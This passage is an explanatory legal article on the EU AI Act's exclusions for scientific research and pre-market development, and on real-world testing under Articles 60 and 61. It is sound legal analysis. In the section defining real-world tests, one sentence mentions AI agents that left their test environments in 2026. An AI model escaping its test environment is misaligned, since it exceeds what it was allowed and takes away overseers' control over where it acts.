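# The EU AI Act's exclusions for scientific research and pre-market development: Articles 2(6) and 2(8)

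## What the two exclusions say

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or education, or built into certain regulated products. Some other systems are subject only to disclosure duties, and a separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. Most of these duties begin when someone places the AI on the market or puts it into service.

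Article 2(6), the scientific research exclusion, concerns AI that people build and use only for science. Article 2(8), the pre-market exclusion, concerns work on any AI before its release. Anything covered by either exclusion is exempt from the whole Act, including its bans. Both exclusions have applied since 2 February 2025, when the Act's first chapter began to apply, according to *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from KAN, a German occupational safety body.

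### The two events that start most duties

"Placing on the market" means making an AI system or a general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. For example, a start-up that launches a free app has placed it on the market.

A provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a deployer for first use, or starts using the system itself within the EU, in both cases for the system's intended purpose. This does not require a market, so a hospital that builds its own triage software and lets its nurses rely on it has put that software into service without selling it.

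The provider is whoever develops the AI, or has it developed, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The hospital in this example is both. According to the definitions printed in AI Act Explorer's *Article 2*, the intended purpose comes from the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation. These documents therefore help determine when the provider's system counts as in service. The definition of putting into service covers systems but not models, which matters for models that companies keep in-house.

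### Article 2(6): AI made only for science

To qualify for the scientific research exclusion, an AI system or model must be "specifically developed and put into service" with scientific research and development as its "sole purpose". Each of these conditions narrows the exclusion.

"Specifically developed" refers to the purpose for which the AI was developed. A physicist who uses a commercial chatbot to analyse data is doing science, but the chatbot was not developed for that, so a laboratory's use of it does not take it outside the Act. The military exclusion in Article 2(3), by contrast, covers systems that armed forces merely use, "with or without modification", exclusively for military purposes. An army can therefore take an ordinary commercial product outside the Act by the way it uses it.

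The phrase "and put into service" in Article 2(6) means that the AI must have a scientific purpose when someone starts to use it, as well as when its makers build it. The paragraph does not mention placing on the market, and researchers and lawyers disagree about what that omission means for a team that publishes its model.

"Sole purpose" is the strictest of the conditions. Read literally, it means a system loses the exclusion if it has any other purpose, for instance if it was built for a study but also helps to run a clinic. The paragraph does not limit the exclusion to universities, so a company's laboratory can qualify if science is the only purpose. The Act does not define scientific research, so it is hard to say exactly what this condition covers.

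The phrase "including their output" extends the exclusion to the predictions, texts or scores that the AI produces. This matters because Article 2(1)(c) applies the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU when their system's output is used inside it. Without the phrase, a research group in Boston that sent its model's predictions to a partner in Lyon might have brought an otherwise excluded system back under the Act.

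### Article 2(8): work before release

The pre-market exclusion covers "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models", whatever the reason for the activity. A company training a hiring tool that it plans to sell across Europe benefits as much as a doctoral student.

Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development only before the provider places the AI on the market or puts it into service. It does not cover experiments on a system already on sale. A provider's own use of a system can count as putting it into service, so the exclusion may end before any customer has seen the product.

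Developers relying on Article 2(8) must still follow applicable Union law during pre-market work. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Article 60 sets conditions for many such trials. Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* also reproduces the definition of general-purpose models, which contains a research exception in slightly different wording.

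| | Scientific research exclusion, Article 2(6) | Pre-market exclusion, Article 2(8) |
|---|---|---|
| What is excluded | A thing: the AI system or model, and its output | An activity: research, testing or development |
| Purpose required | Scientific research and development, and nothing else | None |
| When it ends | No fixed point; it lasts while science remains the sole purpose | When the provider places the AI on the market or puts it into service |
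| Limits | AI built for other purposes stays covered, even when scientists use it | Real-world testing stays covered; other EU law applies |

### What recital 25 adds

Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts may use recitals to interpret the articles, but not to override them. Recital 25 gives the reason for both exclusions: the Act should support innovation, respect freedom of science and not undermine research.

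Recital 25 also separates two kinds of work that Article 2(8) treats as one. In ai-act-law.eu's numbered edition, *Recital 25 No application to scientific research and development*, the third sentence protects scientific research on AI before release, and the fourth extends the same protection to "product-oriented research, testing and development activity". This is the clearest evidence that the legislators meant the pre-market exclusion for commercial developers too. Under the fifth sentence, a system within the Act's scope that comes out of such research must comply once it reaches the market or enters service.

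A later sentence provides that any other AI system researchers use in their work "should remain subject to the provisions of this Regulation" (wording from AI Act Explorer). Software that a laboratory buys to rank applicants for a postdoctoral post is therefore still regulated as a hiring system. The Regulation also still applies to an off-the-shelf emotion recognition product that psychologists use in an experiment.

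The recital ends with a statement that all research should follow recognised ethical and professional standards and comply with applicable Union law. The part about standards appears only in the preamble, with the verb "should", so an authority seems unlikely to fine a laboratory under the AI Act for breaching it. The part about Union law is firmer, because Article 2(8) repeats it with "shall". For example, a team training a model on patient records must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, whether or not the AI Act applies to the model. Product safety and consumer law also continue to apply where their own conditions are met.

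### How the wording came about

The European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 contained neither exclusion. The European Parliament's 2023 list of amendments, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, shows the Commission's text beside Parliament's, and the Commission's column is blank next to both research provisions.

The first version came from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the talks, drafted two additions. The law firm McCann FitzGerald described them in *Council Publishes Proposed Amendments to Draft AI Regulation*. One was almost word for word today's Article 2(6). The other exempted research and development only in so far as it did not lead to or entail placing a system on the market. Taken literally, that would have given little protection to a company whose research was meant to lead to a product. The Council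 of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a progress report from the same month, summarised the change as an exclusion for AI used solely for "research and development", without the word "scientific".

A year later the governments went much further. Their common position, set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) and adopted that December, kept the paragraph on science and added a second one excluding "any research and development activity regarding AI systems". The second paragraph set no end point for the exclusion and made no exception for real-world testing. Those limits appeared only in recital 12b of the preamble, which preserved the duty to comply on release and the rules on real-world tests. The same text contained new articles allowing such tests under safeguards,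 so the governments did intend to regulate them.

Parliament did that on 14 June 2023. Its version covered research, testing and development only before release, and stated that testing in real-world conditions "shall not be covered by this exemption". It also made the exclusion conditional on respect for fundamental rights, gave the Commission power to adopt further rules against "existing and potential abuse", and required a new AI Office to issue guidance. Parliament mentioned AI developed solely for scientific research in a recital but proposed no article excluding it.

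According to European Sources Online's chronology, the negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. The final text combines the two positions. Article 2(6) is the Council's paragraph with AI models added. Article 2(8) follows Parliament's version. It keeps the end point and the sentence on real-world testing but drops the fundamental rights condition and the Commission's power to act against abuse. Most of recital 25 comes from the Council's recital 12b.

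Neither paragraph has changed since. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote two other paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one. It also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for systems tied to regulated products.

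### A worked example: from a study to a licence

Suppose a university team in the EU trains a model to find tumours on lung scans, uses it in its own study, and later licenses it to a company.

The pre-market exclusion applies while the team is training the model, because the team has not released anything or put anything into service. It applies whether the team hopes for a paper or a patent. If the scans can be linked to patients, the GDPR governs them throughout.

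The study stays outside the Act either way, but which exclusion covers it depends on what the team built the model for. If the team built it as a research instrument, to learn about tumours from archived scans, then running it is plausibly the team's own use for the intended purpose. That puts the system into service, so the pre-market exclusion ends and the scientific research exclusion applies instead. If the team meant the model for hospitals from the start, scientific research was never its sole purpose, so Article 2(6) does not apply. But the intended purpose is then diagnosis, and a run on archived scans is only a test, so the pre-market exclusion continues.

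That changes if doctors see the model's results while they are deciding how to treat patients. The system then has a use beyond science, so Article 2(6) may no longer apply, and the study starts to resemble a test in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) does not cover. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article in the health-care trade press, describes the boundaries between laboratory and real-world work, and between scientific and commercial aims, as often blurred, and a hospital study can quickly cross both.

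The effect of the licence depends on what the university supplies. If it commercially supplies a finished diagnostic system under its own name for use in the EU, it places that system on the market and becomes its provider, and neither exclusion covers the system any longer. If it licenses only the trained model, and the company builds a product around it and sells that product under the company's name, the company is the product's provider. The pre-market exclusion then covers the company's own development work until launch. The university's position is less clear in this case, because the definition of placing on the market refers to AI systems and general-purpose models, and a tumour detector on its own may be neither.

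It is also unclear whether Article 2(6) still covers the copy that stays in the laboratory, because neither the article nor the recital addresses the point. There is a fair argument that it does, since the team developed that copy and put it into service solely for science, before there was any licence.

If the product is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale, it will normally count as high-risk, with the main requirements applying from 2 August 2028. Those requirements include documenting the training data and how the developers built the system, so the provider will need records from the beginning of the project, when the Act did not require anyone to keep them.

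## Are the exclusions too narrow or too wide for research?

Some researchers find the exclusions too narrow, mainly because they publish what they build. Other critics, mostly legal scholars, find them too wide because they expect companies to pass off product work as science. There is also disagreement about whether scientists may study the practices the Act bans.

### What researchers asked for

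The earliest complaint was that the Commission's 2021 proposal had no research exclusion. According to *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026), a paper from the University of Tübingen, legal scholars criticised the early drafts for this omission, and the Commission had not assessed how the Act would affect academic research. The legislators addressed this complaint by adding Articles 2(6) and 2(8).

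A few days before negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, an advocacy group called the European Alliance for Research Excellence objected to copyright duties that had been added to the text late. In *European researchers and innovators call for European Institutions to reconsider copyright obligations* (2023), it asked the institutions to reconsider these duties, which it expected to make innovation in Europe harder for start-ups, researchers and academics.

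Article 53(1)(c) still requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, which includes honouring rights holders' requests to keep their works out of data mining. Recital 109 leaves out people who develop or use models for scientific research, as Quintais (2025) points out in *What Is a 'Research Organisation' and Why It Matters*. Start-ups got no similar exemption.

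After the Act became law, the complaints shifted to what the exclusions meant. In *Applicability of EU's AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that companies and their lawyers were among those asking how far the scientific research exclusion reached.

### Publishing a model with a paper

When AI researchers publish a paper, they often upload their code and trained models to public repositories such as GitHub or Hugging Face so that others can check the results and build on them. Major conferences encourage this. Wernick and Meding argue that uploading this material can bring a project under the Act.

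Article 2(8) covers a team's work while it builds and tests an AI system. This exclusion ends once the system is placed on the market, which can include uploading it for anyone in the EU to download, even for free. The team would then need Article 2(6), but that paragraph mentions only putting a system into service, not placing it on the market. Wernick and Meding conclude that Article 2(6) protects a team's own scientific use and direct supply to a research partner, but not publication.

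They also doubt that publishing is itself part of scientific research, because the Oxford dictionary defines research as systematic investigation and a team can investigate without publishing anything. A dictionary definition is weak support for a legal conclusion, and the words missing from Article 2(6) are a better argument.

Even those words allow another reading. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models rather than particular acts, so no part of the Regulation applies to a system that qualifies, not even the rules on placing it on the market. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026) read the paragraph this way in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, a study of medical AI, and treat a system as exempt if its makers release it solely for research. This reading fits the grammar better, but it is hard to show that science is a system's only purpose when a clinic or a recruitment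 firm can download it as easily as a laboratory can. Quintais expects case-by-case decisions when a model first developed for science later reaches the market.

Much AI research would carry few or no duties under any reading of the exclusions, because it does not involve a regulated kind of AI. But if the Act applied to a team that published a system for grading students or ranking job applicants, the team would have to document its data and design choices, ensure accuracy and security, and manage the system's risks throughout its life, including after publication. Fines go up to €15 million for breaches of the high-risk rules and €35 million for breaches of the bans. Wernick and Meding warn that universities can face these fines too. The main high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the immediate legal risk comes from general-purpose models and banned practices.

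Wernick and Meding suggest that Bloom, an openly released multilingual language model, may count as a general-purpose model. The Act's definition of that term excludes models used for research before release, which does not help a team that has just released one. Recital 109 is more favourable to scientists, but a recital cannot create an exemption that the articles lack.

### Is an upload a commercial activity?

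Wernick and Meding consider several objections to their reading, including that freedom of science is a right under Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, so the legislators' silence about publication should not count against researchers. They reply that the Act protects this freedom through its exclusions, which fail to cover a key practice. This does not fully answer the objection, because when a law has more than one possible meaning, EU courts prefer the one that respects the Charter, and Article 2(6) has at least two. Kostov (2026) raises a related concern that the "sole purpose" condition may protect scientific freedom too little, because it separates science from product-oriented research.

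Another objection is that the Act is a product-safety law, and such laws govern finished industrial products, not research results. Wernick and Meding accept that many of the duties address industry, but they answer that the Act also protects fundamental rights and that a system which may keep adapting after release has no clear finishing point. The Act's definitions support them, since a university that develops a system and places it on the market is a provider, just as a manufacturer is.

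The objection about commercial activity is harder to answer. Supply counts as making available on the market only "in the course of a commercial activity", and a doctoral student who uploads a model with a paper is not obviously engaged in one. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, calls for a case-by-case assessment based on factors such as the regularity of supply, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. Non-profit organisations can act commercially, but occasional supply by charities or hobbyists does not count as commercial.

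Wernick and Meding want a broader meaning that covers all professional activity. They point out that public authorities can be providers and that many high-risk uses are in government, so a narrow meaning would let public bodies escape the Act. They also note that the definition of a deployer has an exception for personal, non-professional activity, while the definition of a provider does not.

Neither point is decisive. A ministry that builds a system for its own staff puts it into service, and the definition of "putting into service" has no commercial condition, so the Act applies to the ministry even if "commercial" keeps its ordinary meaning. Someone who gives a system away privately hardly needs the missing exception if only commercial supply counts as placing on the market.

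The objection therefore probably succeeds for a university team that uploads one model with one paper and earns nothing from it. It is weaker for a laboratory that regularly releases and maintains popular models, and weaker still for a company's research unit, whose free releases may attract customers. Projects that universities and companies run together are hard to classify. Michèle Finck's 2026 commentary on the Act, which Wernick and Meding cite, makes the same point about collaborations between different kinds of organisation. No case law has settled the question.

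### How researchers can reduce the risk

Wernick and Meding suggest some precautions but warn that none gives certainty. One is to publish only the trained model, without an interface, because the high-risk duties apply to systems. But an online demonstration can turn the model into a system, and uploading it to certain repositories might do the same. This precaution does not help with general-purpose models, which the Act regulates directly.

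A team can also state in its documentation that the intended purpose is scientific research and label the release as not yet compliant. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider gives it, and someone who later changes that purpose can take on the provider's duties. A label would not protect a team that released a system with obvious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

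Licences are another option. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models allow an open-source licence to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. But a licence that permits only research does not count as open source, so a team that chose one for a general-purpose model would lose the partial exemption for open-source models.

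Wernick and Meding do not expect authorities to make universities a priority. They are more concerned that cautious legal departments will advise against publication even where it is lawful. Based on medical and data researchers' experience with the GDPR, they put the probability that the Act will influence research above 50 per cent.

Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, also compare the AI Act with the GDPR. The GDPR's special rules for research were meant to give scientists flexibility, but its safeguards often became bureaucratic hurdles, especially for small institutions and in health research. They fear that the AI Act will push scientists towards projects that are easy to justify legally and away from medicine and other sensitive fields. But the GDPR applies to research and relaxes some of its rules, whereas a project that clearly meets Article 2(6)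 has no duties under the AI Act.

### Joint projects with companies

In "The AI Act's Research Exemption: A Mechanism for Regulatory Arbitrage?", written in 2023 before the Act's text was final, Liane Colonna, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argued that the exclusions were too wide. Regulatory arbitrage means using gaps in the law to avoid its stricter rules. According to the abstract, which appears in Aalborg University's seminar notice *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), research increasingly involves many disciplines and both public and private organisations, and the draft Act failed to take account of this. Colonna argued that public and private partners could therefore use the exemption to shield themselves from the Act's rules.

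In the *YSEC Yearbook of Socio-Economic Constitutions 2023*, Gill-Pedro and Moberg (2024) write that companies have an incentive to join public institutions, because a company pursuing its own ends can then benefit from an exemption meant to protect public goods such as innovation and the growth of knowledge.

The final text leaves companies less room to avoid the Act by calling product work science. Before release, the label makes little difference, because Article 2(8) excludes that work whatever its purpose. Once a company sells the product, science is plainly no longer the sole purpose. The label matters most for a system already in use but not on sale. Suppose a company and a university hospital use a new tool to sort patient records under a research agreement. As long as they can describe the use as purely scientific, Article 2(6) keeps the tool outside the Act. The exclusion has no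 time limit, and they do not have to tell an authority that they are relying on it.

Purpose is also difficult to check because, as Meszaros and colleagues observe, intentions change and the original one can be hard to prove. In an example they consider unclear, a hospital team starts building a melanoma detector for patients, changes its mind during development, and finishes and uses it only for research. Read literally, Article 2(6) does not cover the detector, because science was not its sole purpose from the beginning. Yet its use is no different from that of a detector built for research from the start.

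The reverse case, in which a scientific project turns out to have commercial value, is more common. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether the system would then lose its exempt status retroactively. Bizzaro and Napolitano ask whether someone would have to check a trained model for compliance all the way back to its origin, which they consider practically impossible. Recital 25 suggests that the system must comply only from the time it reaches the market or enters service.

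Meszaros and colleagues also describe hypothetical ways a developer might disguise real-world testing as laboratory work. The developer could feed live data into a supposedly simulated environment, split a product into several systems and declare only one of them for testing, or send the tests abroad. They expect such schemes to fail because the Act covers systems that affect people in the EU, wherever the provider is. But that reasoning does not fit their example of a Belgian company that has its model tested on patients in India.

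A stricter reading of "sole purpose" would make abuse harder, but it would also bring honest projects under the Act. Some public funders require a university to have a company as a partner even when nobody has a product in mind, and many expect scientists to share their results with industry. Meszaros and colleagues also mention models for predicting disease or responding to disasters, which researchers may want to give to governments for free. If that counts as real-world use, the researchers would have to meet the Act's full duties, and commercial suppliers might replace them.

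EU copyright law has a more concrete test for mixed projects. It gives "research organisations" wider rights to mine texts and data. According to Quintais, such an organisation must either work on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research or have a public-interest mission. It may work with companies, but a company with decisive influence over it must not get preferential access to the results.

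The Hamburg Regional Court applied similar rules to AI in *Kneschke v LAION*, in which a photographer sued a non-profit organisation for including one of his pictures in an open dataset for training AI. The court accepted that LAION was doing non-commercial research, even though companies used the dataset to train their own models. The AI Act has no equivalent test. Borrowing copyright law's test would let authorities look at ownership and access to results instead of intentions. But most company laboratories, which can currently qualify under Article 2(6), would no longer do so, and Quintais warns that member states may apply the definition differently.

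### Research on banned practices

Article 5 prohibits certain AI practices, including some manipulative techniques, social scoring and some uses of facial recognition. Researchers may need to build or examine such systems to find out how they cause harm.

Wernick and Meding saw no research exception for banned practices in the 2025 version of their paper, but in the 2026 version they find "very narrow leeway" for studying them. They reason that legislators put protecting people ahead of innovation when they banned these practices, so Article 2(6) must be read strictly. A team would have to show that it developed the system specifically and solely for science. A laboratory that studied a banned system developed elsewhere could be liable as a deployer.

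The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices are more permissive, and section 2.5.3 applies the research exclusions to these practices as well. The wording of Article 2 supports the Commission, since both exclusions remove the whole Regulation, including the bans in Article 5. Article 2(12), which exempts open-source systems, expressly keeps the bans in place, so the legislators could have done the same for research. However, the guidelines do not bind the courts, so a team relying on them still takes some risk.

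The disagreement matters less for AI systems already on sale. Neither exclusion covers a laboratory that buys such a system for a study, so whether the study is lawful depends on the terms of the Act's prohibitions. For example, the ban on emotion recognition concerns workplaces and education, so it would not stop a study of shoppers but might stop a study of pupils.

### Guidance since the Act was adopted

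Universities have begun to advise their staff on the exclusions. In *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation*, the University of Girona tells researchers that a tool must be both developed and used solely for science, and that tools already on the market do not qualify. This guidance follows the Act's text closely but does not cover whether uploading a model is legally safe.

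Wernick and Meding report that the Commission acknowledged the need for guidelines on both exclusions in its Digital Omnibus proposal of late 2025, mainly because of medical research. They want the Commission to explain when academic publication brings duties under the Act, and whether disclaimers and research-only licences are effective. They would also give researchers who are covered by the Act the same concessions as small companies. According to Wernick and Meding, Finck's 2025 article "In Search of the Lost Research Exemption" also called for the Act to be revised or authoritatively interpreted. They share Finck's view that the scientific research exclusion is precarious.

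Meszaros and colleagues put more weight on preventing abuse. They ask for clearer definitions of scientific research and real-world conditions, and suggest transparency requirements for projects with private partners. Bizzaro and Napolitano would add safe harbours, which are set conditions that researchers could meet to be sure they were complying.

Guidelines could deal with much of this, including what counts as commercial activity for a public repository. But adding publication to Article 2(6) or imposing new transparency duties on joint projects would require the legislators to amend the Act again.

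## Testing in real-world conditions under Article 60

Testing an unreleased system on real people is pre-market work, but the last sentence of Article 2(8) removes it from the exclusion. Without that sentence, a company could run a hiring tool on thousands of applicants, reject some based on its output, and still claim the exclusion for development. Article 60 sets the conditions for such testing of certain high-risk systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the article's current wording.

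### What counts as a real-world test

Under Article 3(57), a test in real-world conditions must be temporary and must use the system for its intended purpose. Checking only whether a hiring tool's servers can handle heavy traffic therefore does not qualify. The test must also take place outside a laboratory or "otherwise simulated environment", so a trial with actors playing the applicants would not count. The definition seems to assume that the developer chooses where the test happens, which was not true of the AI agents that left their test environments in 2026.

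Under the Act's definition, testing in real-world conditions must aim both to gather reliable data and to check that the system conforms to the Act. If a start-up tested its product only to learn whether recruiters liked it, a strict reading would put the test outside this definition. The start-up could then keep the pre-market exclusion, even though the test affected real applicants. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would let developers avoid the rules by leaving one of the two aims out of their plans.

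Under the definition, a real-world test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service, as long as it meets all the conditions of Article 57, on sandboxes, or Article 60. Without this exception, giving a system to its first user for its intended purpose would normally count as putting it into service, and the provider would have to meet the duties for a finished product. A provider that skips a condition, such as consent, risks losing the exception.

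### Which systems Article 60 covers, and from when

The 2024 text of Article 60 covered only the high-risk systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive areas such as hiring and education. The old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* shows that the Digital Omnibus added high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Section A of Annex I, which apply to products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A company can now use Article 60 to test a high-risk tumour detector in a hospital, though it must also follow any separate rules on testing medical devices.

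Section B of Annex I covers cars, aircraft, trains and, since the Omnibus moved it there, machinery. For these products the European Union added Article 60a, which lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests outside sandboxes. A state that allows them must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The framework must require a testing plan agreed with the authority and repeat most of Article 60's conditions. It need not require the system's outputs to be reversible, presumably because some of them, such as a car's braking, cannot be undone.

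The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, but Article 60 has applied only since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* gives the same date for the extended testing rules.

Article 60 arguably covers systems even before the rules that classify them as high-risk apply, which will be in December 2027 at the earliest. It refers to the annexes directly, and a route for testing systems before release is most useful before the main requirements begin. A provider might still argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 60 has nothing to regulate yet.

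### What a provider must do before the test

The provider first writes a real-world testing plan, which describes the test's objectives, methods, location, participants and duration, and how the provider will organise and monitor the test. Article 60 requires the Commission to specify the plan's details in implementing acts, which are binding rules that put a law into practice. The Commission appears not to have adopted such an act yet, as the implementing regulation it adopted on 10 November 2026 concerns sandboxes.

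The provider submits the testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the test will take place. The provider needs the authority's approval for both the plan and the test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, both count as approved in countries where national law recognises tacit approval. In other countries, the provider must wait for a decision.

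It is less clear who approves tests of a system when its provider also developed the general-purpose model it is built on. The European Union gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of many such systems in the Omnibus, but Article 60 still names the national authority as the approver.

The provider must also register the test in an EU database under a single identification number. *Annex IX*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to enter its name and contact details, among other information, and keep the entry up to date. Tests of police, migration and border systems go into a separate, secure section of the database.

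A provider from outside the EU needs a legal representative established there. If another organisation will use the system during the test, the provider must give that organisation instructions and sign an agreement with it on who is responsible for what. Data from the test may leave the EU only with the safeguards that EU law requires. Any ethical review required by EU or national law must still take place, and the bans in Article 5 apply throughout.

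### What applies during the test

A test may last only as long as its objectives require, and no longer than six months. The provider can extend it by up to another six months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Article 60 does not require a second approval for the extension.

People who are vulnerable because of their age or disability must receive appropriate protection, which the article does not define. Qualified staff with enough authority must oversee the test, both at the provider and at any organisation using the system. It must also be possible to effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This condition is easy to meet when a tool suggests a training course, but much harder when someone has already lost a job or missed a treatment because of the system's output.

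Market surveillance authorities can demand information and carry out unannounced inspections of a test, on site or remotely. If they have grounds to think the provider is breaking the conditions, they can order changes, suspend the test or end it. They must give their reasons and explain how the provider can challenge the decision.

The provider must report any serious incident to the authority. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must then reduce the danger immediately. If it can't, it must suspend the test until it has done so, or end the test. It needs a procedure for recalling the system quickly, and it must tell the authority about any suspension and about the final results. Even with approval, the provider remains liable under EU and national law for damage caused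 by the test.

### Informed consent

Article 61 requires the provider to obtain consent from each participant before the test reaches them. The provider must first explain, concisely and clearly:

- the test's nature, aims and possible inconvenience
- its conditions, including how long the person will take part
- the right to refuse, and to withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it
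- how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded
- the test's identification number and a contact for further information

The provider must date and document the participant's consent and give them a copy. A participant who withdraws can demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data, but withdrawal does not affect what the provider has already done.

The only exception to the consent requirement is for law enforcement, where asking for consent may make a test impossible. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people tested, and the police or other provider must delete those people's data afterwards.

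### The sandbox alternative

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of an innovative AI system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with the provider. It can include real-world tests. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) traces the scheme to the Commission's 2021 proposal and notes that the United Kingdom and Norway already had sandboxes for AI.

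Each member state must have a national sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline, or join one that gives it equivalent coverage. The AI Office may also set up a sandbox for the systems it supervises.

| | Test under Article 60 | Test inside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | High-risk systems in Annex III or under the product laws in Section A of Annex I | Innovative AI systems, if the authority selects the project |
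| Waiting time | 30 days, after which silence may count as approval | Up to three months for a decision on the application |
| Length | Six months, plus up to six more | A period suited to the project, which the authority may extend |
| Fines under the Act | No special protection | None if the provider follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith |
| Damage to others | Provider remains liable | Provider remains liable |

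Under Article 76, the authority supervising a sandbox checks that real-world tests comply with Article 60, but it may waive the time limit and the condition on protecting vulnerable people. The power to waive the second condition is surprising because sandboxes are meant to offer closer supervision. The authority must still agree with the provider on safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights.

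The November 2026 implementing regulation sets common rules for sandboxes. According to its preamble, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian page on EU legislation, authorities should take the exit report into account favourably, but leaving a sandbox does not give a system official approval to launch or create a legal presumption that it complies. Small companies take part for free, apart from exceptional costs, while larger ones may have to pay the cost of the service.

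A sandbox therefore suits a provider that is unsure how the law applies to its product and can wait for a place. Article 60 is likely to be faster for a provider that already knows what it must do.

### A worked example: testing a hiring tool

Suppose a start-up in Vienna has built a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain agrees to try it on real applicants for six months. Annex III covers the tool, so Article 60 applies. The start-up sends its plan to the Austrian authority, registers the test and signs an agreement with the chain.

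The first difficulty is consent, because people who need a job may feel unable to refuse. The chain therefore has to offer an equally good alternative in which a person reads the application without the tool. The start-up then learns only about the applicants who agreed, and they may differ from the rest.

The second is reversibility. Once the chain has rejected an applicant on the tool's advice and given the post to someone else, the decision is hard to reverse, so recruiters would need to check the rejections before filling each post. If they found that the tool was unlawfully marking down older applicants, the start-up would probably have to report a serious incident, because EU equality law protects a fundamental right.

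Now suppose the start-up runs the same tool on its own computers, using anonymised applications from earlier years. Nobody gains or loses a job, so this is laboratory testing and the pre-market exclusion covers it. The AI Act requires no approval or consent for this testing and sets no time limit. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, but it does apply to anonymising the applications, and a detailed CV can identify someone even without a name. The start-up can use the old applications to check whether the tool's rankings match past hiring decisions, but not to learn how recruiters react to its advice.

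The start-up could also score live applications and hide the scores until the chain has made its decisions. The tool would then not influence hiring, so this is arguably still laboratory work. But it resembles one of the disguised real-world tests that Meszaros and colleagues describe, so the start-up should keep evidence that no recruiter saw the scores.

The timetable also creates an incentive to launch the tool rather than formally test it first. Until 2 December 2027, the start-up could sell the tool without meeting the main high-risk requirements, and a tool lawfully on the market by then generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly. For about another year, a formal test may therefore involve more duties under the AI Act than a launch.

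### Tests that Article 60 does not cover

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover any real-world testing, but Article 60 provides a procedure only for some high-risk systems. A company that wants to test a customer-service chatbot on real customers has no equivalent procedure outside a regulatory sandbox.

One reading is that the company may go ahead, subject to the few ordinary duties the Act places on such a system, mainly the bans and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Another reading relies on the definition in Article 3(57), under which a test avoids counting as a release only if it meets Article 57 or 60. The chatbot cannot use Article 60, so its first trial with customers outside a sandbox could already put it into service. The company's immediate duties would be much the same, but it would also lose the pre-market exclusion for later laboratory work on that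 chatbot.

Reading the definition's aims strictly leads to a third result. The Act sets hardly any requirements for a chatbot, so a trial may have no conformity to check. The trial would then not count as "testing in real-world conditions", and the pre-market exclusion would continue to apply. The first reading seems the most sensible because it keeps the bans and disclosure duties in place without treating every small trial as a launch.

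The last sentence of Article 2(8) limits only the exclusion in that paragraph, so a system that meets Article 2(6) should stay outside the Act even when scientists use it outside a laboratory. Recital 25, as printed by AI Act Explorer, preserves the rules on sandboxes and real-world testing but separately reaffirms the exclusion for AI made solely for science. Meszaros and colleagues are less confident and raise a concern about disease-prediction models given to governments.

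Much of this disagreement disappears if the question is whether anyone acts on the system's output for a reason other than research. Scientists who forecast traffic on real roads are still only doing research if they just compare the forecasts with what happened. If economists build a CV-ranking tool and persuade a firm to hire with it, they may only want knowledge, but the firm is using the rankings to choose staff, so Article 2(6) probably no longer applies and the economists would need to follow Article 60.

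## Do the exclusions cover unreleased models?

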